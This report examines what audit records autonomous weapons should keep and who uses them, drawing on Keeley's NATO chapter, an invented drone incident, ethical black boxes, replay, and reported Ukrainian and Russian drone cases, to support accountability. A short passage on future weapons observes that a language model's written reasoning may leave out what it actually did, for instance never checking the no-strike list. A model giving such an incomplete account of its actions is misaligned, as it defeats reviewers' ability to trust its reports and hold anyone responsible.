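# What each group needs from the audit records of autonomous weapons

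## What audit records of autonomous weapons are for and who uses them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator carrying out those steps. People still buy the weapon, write the rules it follows, choose where and when to activate it, and supply some of the information it uses. An audit record is stored data that a reviewer can use to reconstruct what the weapon did and the human decisions behind it.

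Testers use audit records to check an autonomous weapon before it enters service, and military units use them to learn from a mission. Engineers search them for faults. After an accident or a disputed attack, investigators, lawyers and ministers need them to explain what happened and to answer for it. In all these tasks the record is only evidence, and somebody has to act on it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little supervision), likewise describes accountability in general as a procedure in which an actor must answer to a forum that can question, judge and require correction, and in which a log is at most evidence.

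### Auditability and traceability

Auditability lets a reviewer establish what a system did and how it came to do it. Traceability lets a reviewer follow a behaviour back to its source, which may be a person, a data file, a component or a design decision. They often go together, but a system can have either without the other.

Suppose an autonomous gun guarding a military base fires on a delivery truck. Its record shows that the recognition software labelled the truck hostile, and the paperwork names the team that built the software and the officer who approved it. The gun is traceable, but it isn't auditable, because it kept none of the images and nobody can establish why the software chose that label. Now suppose instead the record shows that the gun fired because the truck approached at 50 km/h and the gun treats any vehicle faster than 40 km/h as an attacker. That explains the decision,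 so the gun is auditable. But it isn't traceable, because several people could edit the limit, the settings file carries no name or date, and nobody admits to having set it.

If reviewers lack auditability, they know whom to ask but not what to repair. If they lack traceability instead, they can repair the faulty setting but cannot find out how it became wrong or who is responsible.

Other papers define the terms more broadly. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) includes the traceability of data, decisions and processes in auditability, and *Auditable Agents* (2026) includes the ability to attribute responsibility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks that "authorised parties" be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after execution. A broad definition suits a general principle but is risky in a requirement for a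 weapon, because a supplier could deliver only part of what the word covers and the buyer might not notice what is missing. The phrase "authorised parties" also matters more for weapons than for office software, because armed forces will keep much of the record secret.

### Why a machine raises the need

A commander can ask a soldier who fired on the wrong vehicle what he saw and why he fired, but cannot question an autonomous weapon in this way. If the weapon did not store a piece of information, reviewers must do without it or infer it from other sources. Compsim's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a white paper by an American company that sells decision software, observes that reviews of human-controlled systems focus on the human's behaviour, whereas reviews of autonomous weapons will have to focus on the rules in the machine and the information it used.

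Thomas Keeley, an engineer, compares ordinary and autonomous machines in his chapter of the 2015 NATO volume *Autonomous Systems*, edited by Williams and Scharre. The operator of an ordinary machine decides when to press the start button, weighing the manager's instructions against tiredness, safety and the need to clear other workers from the area. An autonomous machine has to do this weighing itself, and can do so only with numbers. Somebody must therefore decide in advance the value of a target, how much risk the machine should accept and how heavily possible harm to bystanders should count. Keeley calls the result a "value system". It is part of the behaviour policy, which is the set of rules, values and thresholds that determine how the machine acts.

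Reviewers can inspect the numbers behind a machine's decision if its designers made them accessible. This is an advantage over reviewing a person's decision because, as Compsim's *KEEL® Technology in support of Mission Planning and Execution* (2016) notes, nobody can look inside a human mind to see the values behind a decision.

Mass production is a further reason to keep audit records. A human gunner makes occasional errors, but machines that run the same behaviour policy will all act alike in similar situations, so one flaw repeats in every copy. Keeley compares this to a weakness in Microsoft Windows, which exposes everyone who uses it. The record of a single incident can therefore justify withdrawing a whole fleet, and a single correction can repair the fleet. This applies only to causes that the copies share. A dirty lens affects one weapon, and a wrong map affects only the weapons that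 carry it. Reviewers need a record good enough to distinguish these causes from a flaw in the policy before anyone decides what to do with the other weapons.

Even tested weapons need audit records. Keeley expects autonomous machines to face tasks that nobody has tested in their exact form, and adversaries to change their tactics whenever the old ones stop working.

### What reviewers examine

Keeley's chapter is the main early survey of who needs to audit autonomous systems and for what. It covers machines that have fixed inputs and outputs but can take on new goals and adapt to them, and leaves out machines that could extend their own capabilities or reproduce. He divides the subject into four levels, each with its own people in charge: administration, tactical decision making, system architecture and sources of information.

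One of his examples shows how the levels differ. An outside reviewer asks why a system failed to see children playing next to a building before destroying it. At the level of administration, where commanders and buyers choose which machine to use for which objective, someone may have sent a machine that could not detect people near a building. At the level of tactical decision making, where experts write the behaviour policy, the machine may have detected the children but the policy gave their presence too little weight. At the level of system architecture, which covers the operating software and control code, a programming error could have discarded the detection before it reached the decision logic. The last level, sources of information, includes sensors and the people who supply data, so the cause there could be a failing camera or an old report that the area was empty.

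How well a reviewer can investigate these possibilities depends on the depth of the audit. A high-level audit establishes which inputs the system used when it acted and, by elimination, which it did not. Keeley suggests using an influence diagram, where arrows between labelled bubbles show what affects what. He wants software to draw the diagram directly from the behaviour policy, so that reviewers can be sure it matches what the machine runs. In the example, such an audit would show whether the presence of people near the building was an input to the decision.

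A detailed audit establishes how the system weighed and combined its inputs, how old and trustworthy each input was, and which earlier decisions led to the one under review. Keeley uses a fuel gauge to show why the weighting is hard to follow. The fuel level matters little when the tank is half full and a great deal when it is nearly empty, so its weight may follow a steep curve. The curve shifts if the drive train is damaged, if the machine has to take a detour, or if news arrives about where fuel is available. Distance to a target is even harder to follow, because moving closer may improve the shot but also increases the danger and uses up fuel needed for the return. A reviewer who sees only that the system considered fuel and distance learns very little about why the machine kept going.

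Audits can also be proactive, to understand and predict the system's behaviour, or reactive, to establish after an event why the system did what it did. Either kind can be high-level or detailed. For example, a lawyer might check before release how a behaviour policy turns "anticipated military advantage" into a number, then re-examine that number after a disputed attack, with the values the weapon was using when it fired.

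### Keeley's eleven interested parties

Keeley lists eleven parties and marks which of them have an interest in high-level audits, detailed audits and traceability. His "policy maker" is the subject matter expert who writes the machine's behaviour policy, although the subtitle of the book containing his chapter, *Issues for Defence Policymakers*, uses the word in its ordinary political sense. "Behaviour-policy author" is a clearer name for the expert, and it leaves "policy maker" free for ministers, legislators, regulators and diplomats.

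The table takes each party's interests from Keeley's written descriptions, which are fuller than his marks.

| Keeley's party | What it wants to know | Depth of audit and use of traceability |
|---|---|---|
| Government and regulatory organisations | Whether the machine carries out their positions, and whether they can assure the public that it is safe and effective | High-level at first; later, tracing in order to assign responsibility |
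| Policy "maker" (behaviour-policy author) | Whether the behaviour policy works as intended and how to correct it | Detailed; high-level mainly to explain the policy to others; tracing to the root cause, partly because any inquiry will target this person |
| Safety organisations | Whether the behaviour policy and its code are sound | Detailed, before and after deployment, and repeated as the policy changes |
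| International humanitarian organisations | How the system values human life and affects populations | Mostly after deployment; probably no access to a detailed audit |
| Lawyers | Whether the behaviour policy agrees with international law and the rules of engagement | Review before release; review and tracing when something goes wrong |
| Operations, acquisition staff and product owners | Whether the system delivers what they chose it for | Usually high-level; tracing after failures, to change what they buy |
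| System engineers and architects | How information sources connect to the behaviour policy | High-level, mainly before production |
| Software engineers | Whether they have integrated those sources correctly | High-level; every kind of audit if they translate the policy into code by hand |
| Field commanders | Whether the whole system performed, and whether an adversary tricked it | After-mission reviews; tracing, especially to information they supplied themselves |
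| Civilian population of the countries or organisations using the system | Whether its performance agrees with their view of the world and justifies its cost | Detailed only if things go very wrong, and then through a public review |
| Civilians and others on the receiving end | No description | No description |

The list is Keeley's own judgement. He reports no interviews or survey data, and he hedges many entries with "likely" or "probably". The empty last row is a serious gap, because the people whom a weapon harms have an obvious interest in its record and the least power to obtain it. Testers and maintenance technicians have no row. The chapter discusses testing at length and mentions checking a sensor's output as a maintenance task, but it assigns this work mainly to the behaviour-policy author and the engineers. An army would normally want someone other than the author of a behaviour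 policy to test it, and the technician who replaces a faulty sensor in the field is unlikely to have designed it.

Keeley also has a commercial interest. He is the president of Compsim and the inventor of KEEL, its patented technology for writing decision rules graphically. When Helena Keeley (2020), the company's chief executive, wrote to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology about explainable AI, she listed six patents and described the NATO chapter as an explanation of how KEEL meets the needs of autonomous systems. Compsim advertises "100% explainable and auditable operational policies". This interest is little reason to doubt the list of parties, which would look much the same whatever software a weapon used, but it is a good reason for caution about the chapter's technical promises. Keeley compares two ways of building a behaviour policy and favours the one that needs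 a graphical language of the kind he sells. His claim that a review of critical decisions should take under 30 minutes rests on the company's own material.

KEEL is an expert system in which people state explicitly how each factor influences the others, so a detailed audit can display values that a person chose. A neural network trained on examples contains a vast number of internal values that nobody chose individually, and a reviewer could not learn from them why the network misclassified a truck as an attacker. Keeley's distinction between high-level and detailed audits still applies to a weapon with such a network, but the detailed audit is much harder than his chapter suggests.

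### Seven groups and their questions

Later work on civilian systems supports the idea that different users need different evidence. Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2: transparency* describes a standards project of the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, that set out to define testable levels of transparency for each category of audience. *When Agents Act Unwatched* covers the needs of affected third parties, which Keeley left out. They may need only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the name of the responsible organisation and a route to correction. The paper also warns that a single trace rarely serves every audience without being adapted, because a full trace may expose sensitive data and a summary may omit what someone needs to challenge a decision. It recommends separate views for separate roles, all connected to the same source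 record.

For weapons, dividing users by task is more useful than dividing them by organisation, as Keeley does, because one organisation may perform several tasks. The table below adds testers and technicians and groups the engineers under the manufacturer. The behaviour-policy author may also work for the manufacturer, although Keeley recommends that military personnel write these policies. Humanitarian organisations and people affected by attacks are not listed separately because they will mostly have to pursue their questions through lawyers and policy makers, who are more likely to get access to the record.

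| Group | Task | Main question | Nearest of Keeley's parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Verify the weapon's behaviour before it enters service | Did it do the right thing for the right reason, and will it do so again? | None |
| Commanders | Review a mission and decide what to change | What happened, and what should the unit do differently next time? | Field commanders |
| Technicians | Find and repair the fault in a particular weapon | Which part, data or instruction caused the malfunction? | None |
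| Manufacturers | Correct the design | Do other copies share the flaw, and what change will remove it? | System and software engineers |
| Safety staff | Investigate accidents and prevent their repetition | How did the harm come about, and which safeguard failed? | Safety organisations |
| Lawyers | Judge legality and assign responsibility | Was the weapon, and this use of it, lawful, and who must answer for it? | Lawyers |
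| Policy makers | Set rules and answer to parliaments, other states and the public | Are these weapons under adequate human control, and can the government show it? | Government and regulatory organisations |

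## Deciding what the weapon must record

The seven groups can use only the data that a weapon stored, and designers usually choose what it stores long before anyone asks a question. *When is logging sufficient* (2025), a paper on digital forensics, proposes judging a log by the questions an investigator can answer from it. Weapon designers can apply this test in advance by listing the questions and working out what data is needed to answer them.

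### An invented incident

In this invented incident, an army sends a drone to attack armoured vehicles in a set area for 30 minutes, and the drone destroys a civilian truck. Its log contains four relevant entries:

- The no-strike list on board, which names places and objects that the force must not attack, was nine hours old.
- At minute 12 the drone issued a warning that its camera lens was fogging.
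- At minute 18 it lost the link to its operator.
- At minute 21 the camera software gave the truck a score of 0.81 for "armoured vehicle", and the radar software gave it 0.42.

The behaviour policy takes the higher of the two scores and permits an attack if that score reaches 0.75, so the drone attacked. When engineers replay the decision using the average of the two scores, 0.615, the drone does not attack.

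The attack therefore depended on how the policy combined the scores. These entries don't show whether the fog raised the camera's score, whether headquarters had issued a newer no-strike list, who chose the higher-score rule, or what else the drone could have done at minute 21. The score of 0.81 also can't be read as an 81% chance of an armoured vehicle unless somebody has compared many such scores with what the vehicles turned out to be.

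### From questions to data items

The table lists nine data items that a weapon's audit record should contain, with the question that each one helps to answer.

| Data item | What to store | What reviewers cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration record | Exact versions of the hardware, software, recognition models, behaviour policy and mission data | Which version to replay, and which other drones carry the same rule |
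| Human inputs and approvals | Who set the area, time limit, target type and thresholds, who approved the launch, and every command during the flight | Which choices people made and which they left to the machine |
| Sensor inputs with time and age | Images, radar returns and outside data such as the no-strike list, with the times of measurement, arrival and use | Whether the drone acted on old or damaged information |
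| Intermediate scores | Each sensor's score for each label, and the combined score | Whether the error lay in recognising the truck or in combining the scores |
| Rejected alternatives | Other labels and actions that the software considered, with their values | Whether the drone could have waited or looked again |
| Warnings | The start and end of each warning, and the policy's response | Whether the fogging warning had any effect |
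| Link status | Connection, signal strength, and messages sent and received | Whether a person could have intervened |
| Action | The command to the weapon and what the hardware then did | Whether the drone fired where the policy aimed |
| Observed effect | Images and readings after the impact, and later reports from the ground | What the drone hit |

The configuration record connects the flight to the decisions people made before it. Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) argues that traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how it came into being and for what purpose. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends traceability beyond a system's operation to its development, testing and the behaviour of its users. This history can stay in files on the ground if the drone records version identifiers exact enough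 to lead a reviewer to the right ones.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) describes what such files might contain. The paper covers civilian decisions, such as those on credit and welfare, and borrows its approach from English administrative law, under which courts mostly examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was right. It divides the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and calls for records at every stage. For the drone, the commissioning records might explain why the army wanted a policy that trusts the more confident sensor. The model-building records would cover where the training images came from, who labelled them, and which designs the engineers tried and abandoned.

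Cobbe and colleagues also insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice tends to differ from written procedure. The army's rules might require staff to load an up-to-date no-strike list before every launch, but only the log can show which list the drone carried.

Some information goes out of date faster than other information. Keeley's chapter in Williams and Scharre contrasts the location of a building with that of a person or of friendly forces. After nine hours, an entry for a hospital is probably still correct, but one for a moving aid convoy is probably wrong. Each entry should therefore have its own date, rather than one date for the whole list.

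Time stamps show the order of events but not which events led to which. *When is logging sufficient* identifies this causal information as crucial and absent from conventional logs, and proposes tracking it with "gretel numbers". The drone's log records the fogging warning nine minutes before the attack but does not show whether the policy received it. If the policy received the warning and did not use it, the behaviour-policy author needs to correct the policy, but if the camera software passed on only the score, the engineers who connected the two need to correct the connection. One simple remedy is to number every event and store with each decision the numbers of the events it used.

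The same applies outside the drone. *Decision Provenance* (2018) recommends recording the flow of data through a whole chain of systems, including who supplied it, how each system processed it and what staff did. For the no-strike list, that chain runs from headquarters to the person who loaded it onto the drone.

Even a complete chain might not settle whether loading that list was reasonable. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper about software written largely by AI agents, distinguishes tracing a step from asking whether the evidence available at the time justified it. The unit has something to explain if headquarters had published a newer list six hours before launch, but it may have done all it could if the list on board was the latest. The drone cannot record a list it never received, so headquarters must keep a dated history of every list it issued.

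After an attack, a record of the options the weapon rejected can help show how to prevent a similar one. Designers may be tempted to leave these options out because software normally discards them at once. If the policy could have sent the drone round for a second look and gave that option almost the same value as attacking, a small adjustment might be enough. If the policy contained no such option, its author would have to add one.

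The observed effect is also hard to record, because some drones are themselves the warhead and are destroyed in the attack. The drone in the incident had no link for sending a last picture. A requirement should therefore specify another source for this item, such as a second aircraft or a patrol, and who adds its report to the record.

### The ethical black box

Flight data recorders offer a precedent. Larger aircraft began to carry them in 1958, and those on modern aircraft store more than 1,000 parameters. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry an equivalent device, and argued that it would be critical to discovering how and why a robot caused an accident. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that standards bodies work with academia and industry on audit-trail requirements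 for safety-critical AI.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) gives a detailed draft specification for a data recorder in social robots, which are robots designed to interact with people. The recorder collects data from the robot's sensors, its actuators (the motors and other parts that move it) and its decision-making software. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. A weapon needs the same separation, because a faulty recorder must not be able to delay or trigger an attack.

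Much of the draft would carry over to the drone. It has separate fields for an actuator's commanded position and the position it reaches. It stores the robot's clock time alongside the recorder's, in case they differ. It also has fields for connection status and signal strength, and for a decision code with an optional reason. In one sample record, a wheeled robot turns left, and the stated reason is "obstacle detected". Two of its infrared sensors show higher values than the rest, so a reviewer can check the reason against the readings. The drone's record should allow the same check, because a reason such as "armoured vehicle detected" is of little use without the scores and images it was based on.

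Other choices in the draft would not suit a weapon. Apart from basic details such as the date and a checksum, the only operational data it requires is the robot's clock time. Sensor readings, decisions and link status are optional, as are the robot's version and serial number. The draft has no dedicated field for scores or rejected alternatives, although manufacturers can define their own. It also allows only one record describing the robot, so after a software update that record might describe the new version while data from the old one remained in storage.

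The suggested recording rates are also too low. Winfield and colleagues suggest, as possible defaults, recording one set of movement and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds and one camera image every 10 seconds. A truck travelling at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres in 2 seconds and 139 metres in 10, so the nearest stored image might not show the truck. When the recorder is full, it overwrites its oldest data. This suits a robot that runs all day, but the drone flew on for up to nine minutes after the attack, and a small recorder could have lost the fogging warning by the time the drone landed. A weapon's recorder should reserve enough space for the whole mission.

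### What fits in storage

Storage for the 30-minute mission depends mainly on how much of the camera's output the drone keeps. An event record of 2 kB, written ten times a second for 1,800 seconds, comes to 36 MB. Compressed video at 4 Mbit/s adds 900 MB. Raw colour video, at 1,920 × 1,080 pixels per image, 3 bytes per pixel and 30 images per second, takes about 336 GB.

| What the drone keeps | Size for 30 minutes | What reviewers can do | What they give up |
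|---|---|---|---|
| Events only | 36 MB | Follow the scores, warnings and link status, and replay the rule that combined the scores | Any view of the truck, and any check on the recognition software |
| Events and compressed video | 936 MB | Also see roughly what the camera saw | Fine detail, and an exact rerun of the recognition software |
| Events and raw video | About 336 GB | Also rerun the recognition software on exactly the same images | Space, weight and power on the drone, and time when copying and searching the data |

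Compressed video is about 370 times smaller than raw video because it discards detail that people are unlikely to notice, but recognition software may be sensitive to that detail. If engineers run the compressed images through the drone's software and get 0.74 instead of 0.81, they cannot tell whether compression or the wrong software version caused the difference. Compression may also blur the image in a way that resembles light fogging. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) accepts sampled and compressed images for social robots, which is reasonable if people will look at them but less so if software must process them again.

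Most reviews don't need raw video, and sending it over a 4 Mbit/s link would take almost eight days. Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything often requires vast storage and leaves reviewers with too much information to use effectively. Even the drone's small event log contains 18,000 records, so reviewers need an index that takes them directly to warnings and attacks.

A compromise is to keep events and compressed video for the whole mission and raw images only around important moments. Twenty seconds of raw video takes 3.7 GB, so a mission with one attack would need less than 5 GB. If only an attack triggers raw recording, however, reviewers would have no raw images from minute 12, when the lens began to fog. They would also have none of the trucks that the drone correctly did not attack, which they need to judge how well it distinguishes trucks from armoured vehicles. Warnings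 and scores just below the threshold should trigger raw recording too.

The weapon could instead store the exact images that its recognition software receives, which are often smaller than the camera's originals. If the drone's software works on colour images of 640 × 640 pixels ten times a second, these take about 22 GB for the mission. Engineers could then rerun the recognition software for the entire flight, but they could not examine details lost when the software shrank or cropped the picture, such as a red cross that became too small to see.

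### Behaviour policies that people write

At minute 21 the drone combined two kinds of software. People wrote the rule that takes the higher score and compares it with 0.75. The camera's score probably came from a neural network trained on example images. Reviewers can trace the steps of the written rule much further than those of the network. How easily they can trace the rule depends partly on how people produced it, and Keeley compares two methods of doing so.

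Keeley describes Approach A, conventional software development, in ten steps. An expert describes the policy in a text document. A mathematician translates the text into formulas, and a software engineer translates the formulas into code, debugs it and makes it testable. The mathematician refines the formulas, the engineer may document the design, and the expert tries the result in a simulator. If the behaviour is wrong, the expert revises the text and the cycle repeats. Legal and safety reviews may take place before, during and after this cycle.

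Each translation can change the policy. Suppose the expert wrote "attack if the sensors indicate an armoured vehicle". The mathematician might take this to mean that one sensor is enough, that both must agree, or that their scores should be averaged. For the truck, these interpretations give scores of 0.81, 0.42 and 0.615, and only the first leads to an attack. If the army keeps only the code, reviewers can see that it uses the higher score but not whether the expert wanted that. Under Approach A, the configuration record should therefore identify the text, the formulas and the code, and the people who approved each.

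Approach B has four steps. The expert builds the policy in an interactive graphical language, changing values to see the effect, and lawyers and safety staff review the policy in the same form. A tool then generates the code. The expert tests the code in a simulator, revises the diagram if necessary, and returns to the beginning when the problem changes. Keeley equates the first step with the first seven steps of Approach A. He adds that after a mission, reviewers can examine the policy in the form its author used. Under Approach A, they must read code or rely on a display of recorded values that may omit how the values interact.

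Approach B has the advantage of eliminating two manual translations, but it makes reviewers depend on the code generator. Keeley points out that programmers already trust compilers, which turn their code into machine instructions. But popular compilers have a great many users who find and report errors, and a specialised code generator for weapons would have few. The configuration record should therefore include the generator's version and the code it produced. Keeley, whose company sells such a language, argues for Approach B without measuring either approach.

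For a rule as simple as the drone's, the choice of language hardly matters. One line of code can express it, and most reviewers could understand that line after a short explanation. A graphical language becomes more useful when dozens of factors, such as fuel, distance and risk, affect one another. But it does not make the policy right, because if an author draws the higher-score rule, the weapon will follow it exactly.

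### Models that learn from examples

Neither approach covers the network that produced the camera's score of 0.81. This kind of network turns an image into numbers and passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition to produce a score for each label. Training adjusts the values used in these calculations until the scores fit the example images.

A log of the image and the score does not record which features of the image mattered. The truck's load may have resembled a gun barrel, fog may have blurred its windows, or most armoured vehicles in the training images may have stood on dirt tracks, as the truck did. The image and score fit all of these explanations, and each calls for a different correction. Storing every internal value of the network would add millions of unlabelled numbers that engineers can recalculate anyway from the exact image and model.

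Cobbe and colleagues describe this difficulty as a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and human reasoning. They argue that reviewers should look beyond the model, because the problem often lies in what people used it for or in what its designers assumed. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) likewise gives more weight to recording assumptions and choices than to explaining each behaviour.

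Development records can be enough to act on. If they show that no training image came from a fogged lens, the manufacturer has a defect to correct and the commander has a reason not to fly in damp weather. Both can act without knowing which pixels raised the score to 0.81. But the records cannot prove that the missing images caused this particular error. Engineers have to experiment with the drone's software to establish that.

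### What replay adds

Engineers can experiment by replaying the recorded event. They install the versions named in the configuration record, feed in the recorded inputs in their original order, and check that they get the original result before testing anything else. If the camera software gives the original 0.81, they can then change one thing at a time. If it gives 0.79, something is missing from the record or wrong with the setup, and conclusions from further tests are doubtful.

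Changes to the combination rule need only the two scores from the event log. The threshold in these examples remains 0.75.

| Rule | Combined score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score (the original rule) | 0.81 | Attack |
| Average | 0.615 | No attack |
| Camera counts for 90%, radar for 10% | 0.771 | Attack |
| Camera counts for 80%, radar for 20% | 0.732 | No attack |
| Higher score, after a 10% cut to the camera's score because of the fogging warning | 0.729 | No attack |

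The last row is perhaps the most informative. It shows that even a modest response to a warning the drone had issued nine minutes earlier would have prevented the attack.

Averaging the scores can also prevent an attack on a real target. If an armoured vehicle under a camouflage net has a camera score of 0.40 and a radar score of 0.95, the original rule, which uses the higher score, permits an attack, but the average of 0.675 does not. Somebody may have chosen the original rule for this case, so these results do not show that the average is better in general. To compare the rules fairly, engineers must replay them on many recorded encounters, including those in which the drone did not attack.

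Replaying the network requires more data. With the exact image from minute 21, engineers could digitally remove the haze and see whether the score falls. They could also add haze to clear images of other trucks and see whether those scores rise. These tests would give better evidence about the fog than the log alone, although artificial haze may differ from condensation on a real lens.

Replay can fail to reproduce a result even with the right software version. Some programs use random numbers, so the log must include the starting value used to generate them. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the last digits through rounding. This could change the decision when a score is very close to the threshold, such as 0.7500001 against a threshold of 0.75. Software that tracks a vehicle from image to image also uses data from earlier images, so engineers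 may have to start the replay some minutes before the decision.

A replay also becomes unreliable once the simulated weapon does something the real one did not. Suppose engineers run the average rule from launch and the simulated drone turns away from a vehicle at minute 15. From then on, the recorded images no longer match the simulated drone's position. The engineers must continue in a simulator, and their conclusions depend on how well it represents the terrain, the weather and the sensors.

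### Explanations and written reasoning

Explanation methods are meant to show what mattered to a network. A common type produces a heat map, which marks the parts of an image that most affected the score. If the map for minute 21 highlights the truck's load, engineers may suspect that the load raised the score. The map alone does not confirm this, because different methods can highlight different parts of the same image. It also does not show why the network associated the load with armour. Engineers can test their suspicion by covering the load in the recorded image and running the network again. If the score stays near 0.81, the heat map was misleading. This test needs the exact image, which is another reason to keep some raw data.

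Even an accurate explanation of the score would leave out the age of the no-strike list, the choice of the higher-score rule and the decision to continue after the link failed. An army that buys an explanation tool therefore still needs all nine data items.

Future weapons may use a language model to plan a mission, and such a model can write out its reasoning in ordinary sentences. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes an audit trail for software agents built on language models. It records each use of an outside tool, along with the tool's settings, the request that led to its use, the model's reasoning and the time. Entries are made before and after each action, and when an error occurs. In a weapon, an entry made before an action would leave some evidence even if the system were destroyed while carrying it out.

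A model's written reasoning is easy to read, but it may omit what the model did. For example, a model might plan an attack without checking the no-strike list and not mention this in its reasoning. A log of its tool use would show that it never opened the list. A weapon's record should therefore keep the written reasoning together with the inputs, tool use and actions, so that reviewers can compare them. No requirement should accept the reasoning as a substitute for the other items.

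## Keeping the record from being lost or altered

Reviewers can use a record only if it survives until they read it and they can tell whether anyone has changed it. The table shows how six common failures would apply to the drone that destroyed the truck.

| Failure | Effect on the drone's record | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon destroys itself | The scores from minute 21 vanish | Keep or send data elsewhere before impact |
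| An enemy jams the link | Nothing sent after minute 18 arrives | Record on board, and send important data early |
| New data overwrites old | The next flight erases the fogging warning | Copy the recorder before the drone flies again |
| Clocks disagree | Reviewers put events in the wrong order | Number the entries and compare the clocks |
| An enemy captures the recorder | The army loses the log and the enemy reads it | Encryption, and a second copy |
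| An insider edits the file | The fogging warning disappears | Hashes, signatures and an outside witness |

Clock errors matter most when reviewers combine records from different machines. Suppose that on another mission a ground station logs an order to abort at 14:20:30, and the drone logs its attack at 14:21:00. The drone appears to have attacked after the order. But if its clock was 40 seconds fast, it attacked at 14:20:20, before the operator sent the order. Many drones take their time from satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or imitate. The recorder should therefore log the ground station's time next to its own at launch, with every message and after landing. Numbering the drone's entries also preserves their sequence even if its clock jumps.

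### One-way weapons

A one-way weapon flies into its target and explodes, usually destroying its recorder. Sending the whole log back during the flight rarely works. At 100 kbit/s, the drone's 36 MB event log would take 48 minutes to send, but the flight lasted only 30 minutes.

Sending the entries in the order they occur would also lose some of the most useful ones. The drone writes 160 kbit of log per second, faster than the link can send it, so a backlog grows from the start. By minute 18, when the link failed, the drone would have sent 13.5 MB, which covers only the first 11 minutes and 15 seconds. It would not yet have sent the fogging warning from minute 12.

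The designer must therefore choose what to send first. If warnings and attack decisions go first, the fogging warning takes less than a second to send. Sending only one routine entry per second uses 16 kbit/s and leaves 84 kbit/s for pictures, enough for a 50 kB image about every five seconds.

Before launch, the unit can store a test image from each camera, the configuration record, the approvals and the no-strike list on the ground. The weapon does not need to carry this data, so storing it adds no weight to the weapon.

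Suppose the drone in the incident had been a one-way weapon with these arrangements. Investigators would still have the nine-hour-old no-strike list, the fogging warning, and the ground station's record of the lost link. They would not have the two scores, because the link had been down for three minutes when the drone calculated them. They could run the stored software on pictures of similar trucks, but this would show only what the drone might have done.

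A second aircraft could relay the scores, or the drone could send them in a short burst on another frequency just before impact. Both methods require the drone to transmit, which helps an enemy find it. An army may reasonably prefer that the drone not transmit, but it then gives up evidence, and a named person should approve that choice.

The remaining option is a recorder that survives the drone's destruction. Airliners carry theirs in armoured cases that weigh several kilograms, which is too heavy for many small drones. These cases are also built to withstand crashes and fires, not a warhead exploding beside them. A drone could instead release a small memory capsule before impact, but someone would have to find it, and in enemy territory the enemy may well do so first.

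### The Bakhmut test

A reported Ukrainian test shows how little evidence can remain. New Scientist reported the test on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The magazine's source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described sending ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier.

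The Ukrainian news site Главком reports in *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* that the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to full autonomy and attacked whatever their software recognised in the chosen area. The operators saw no video and could not intervene. The Ukrainians then sent piloted drones to look at the area. In Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Kokhanovskyy gives the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Nobody has published video or other proof of the attack, according to 24 Канал's *Автономный украинский дрон тайно уничтожал российских солдат*.

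The result is therefore an inference from what the drone pilots saw later, passed on by one person two years after the event. The reported number of dead also varies, with "a couple" becoming two soldiers in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) and several in Главком. Small Wars Journal adds "if true" and notes that Kokhanovskyy wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. That gives him a reason to present the test as a success.

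Pictures of the aftermath can show bodies and a wrecked truck, but not whether artillery had hit the truck earlier, whether a soldier was trying to surrender, or what the drones detected but did not attack. The accounts also don't explain what happened to all ten drones. Several may have struck the truck, and others may have crashed or hit something that nobody looked for. Photographs of the area taken just before the attack would have settled some of these questions with little effort, and a piloted drone observing from a distance would have settled more.

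Jamming stops a drone from sending its record but not from storing it, and a reusable drone can bring the record back. The evidence is lost when a weapon transmits nothing and also destroys itself. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) is therefore too broad in arguing, in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, that no one can verify, even afterwards, what drones saw or targeted on jammed missions behind enemy lines.

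### Evidence from captured drones

Some one-way weapons fail to explode, so their records can survive. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals and carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Other drones used in the Russian attacks did not detonate and stayed largely intact, and investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. Because the Russians had not encrypted the data, the investigators could read the stored terrain images and the code, which showed what kinds of target the drones had been trained to attack. They concluded that an operator chose the petrol station and that the drone was to find its own target there, such as propane tanks.

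It is less clear which drone the data came from. Meduza says the unencrypted computer came from the drone that struck the city, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* mentions computers in the wreckage of other drones. If the data came from another drone, it describes the type of weapon but not necessarily the version that killed the three people.

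In either case, the investigators recovered something close to a configuration record, but the reporting mentions no flight log. The Insider also reports that the drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby. The terrain images and target types cannot explain that failure. Investigators would need the drone's last camera images and steering commands.

### Encryption and what a captured log teaches

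An army that launches such weapons should expect the enemy to recover some of them. Encryption can protect the log well because the recorder only has to write it, not read it. The recorder can encrypt each entry with a public key while the private key needed to decrypt it stays at the base, so capturing the recorder doesn't give the enemy that key.

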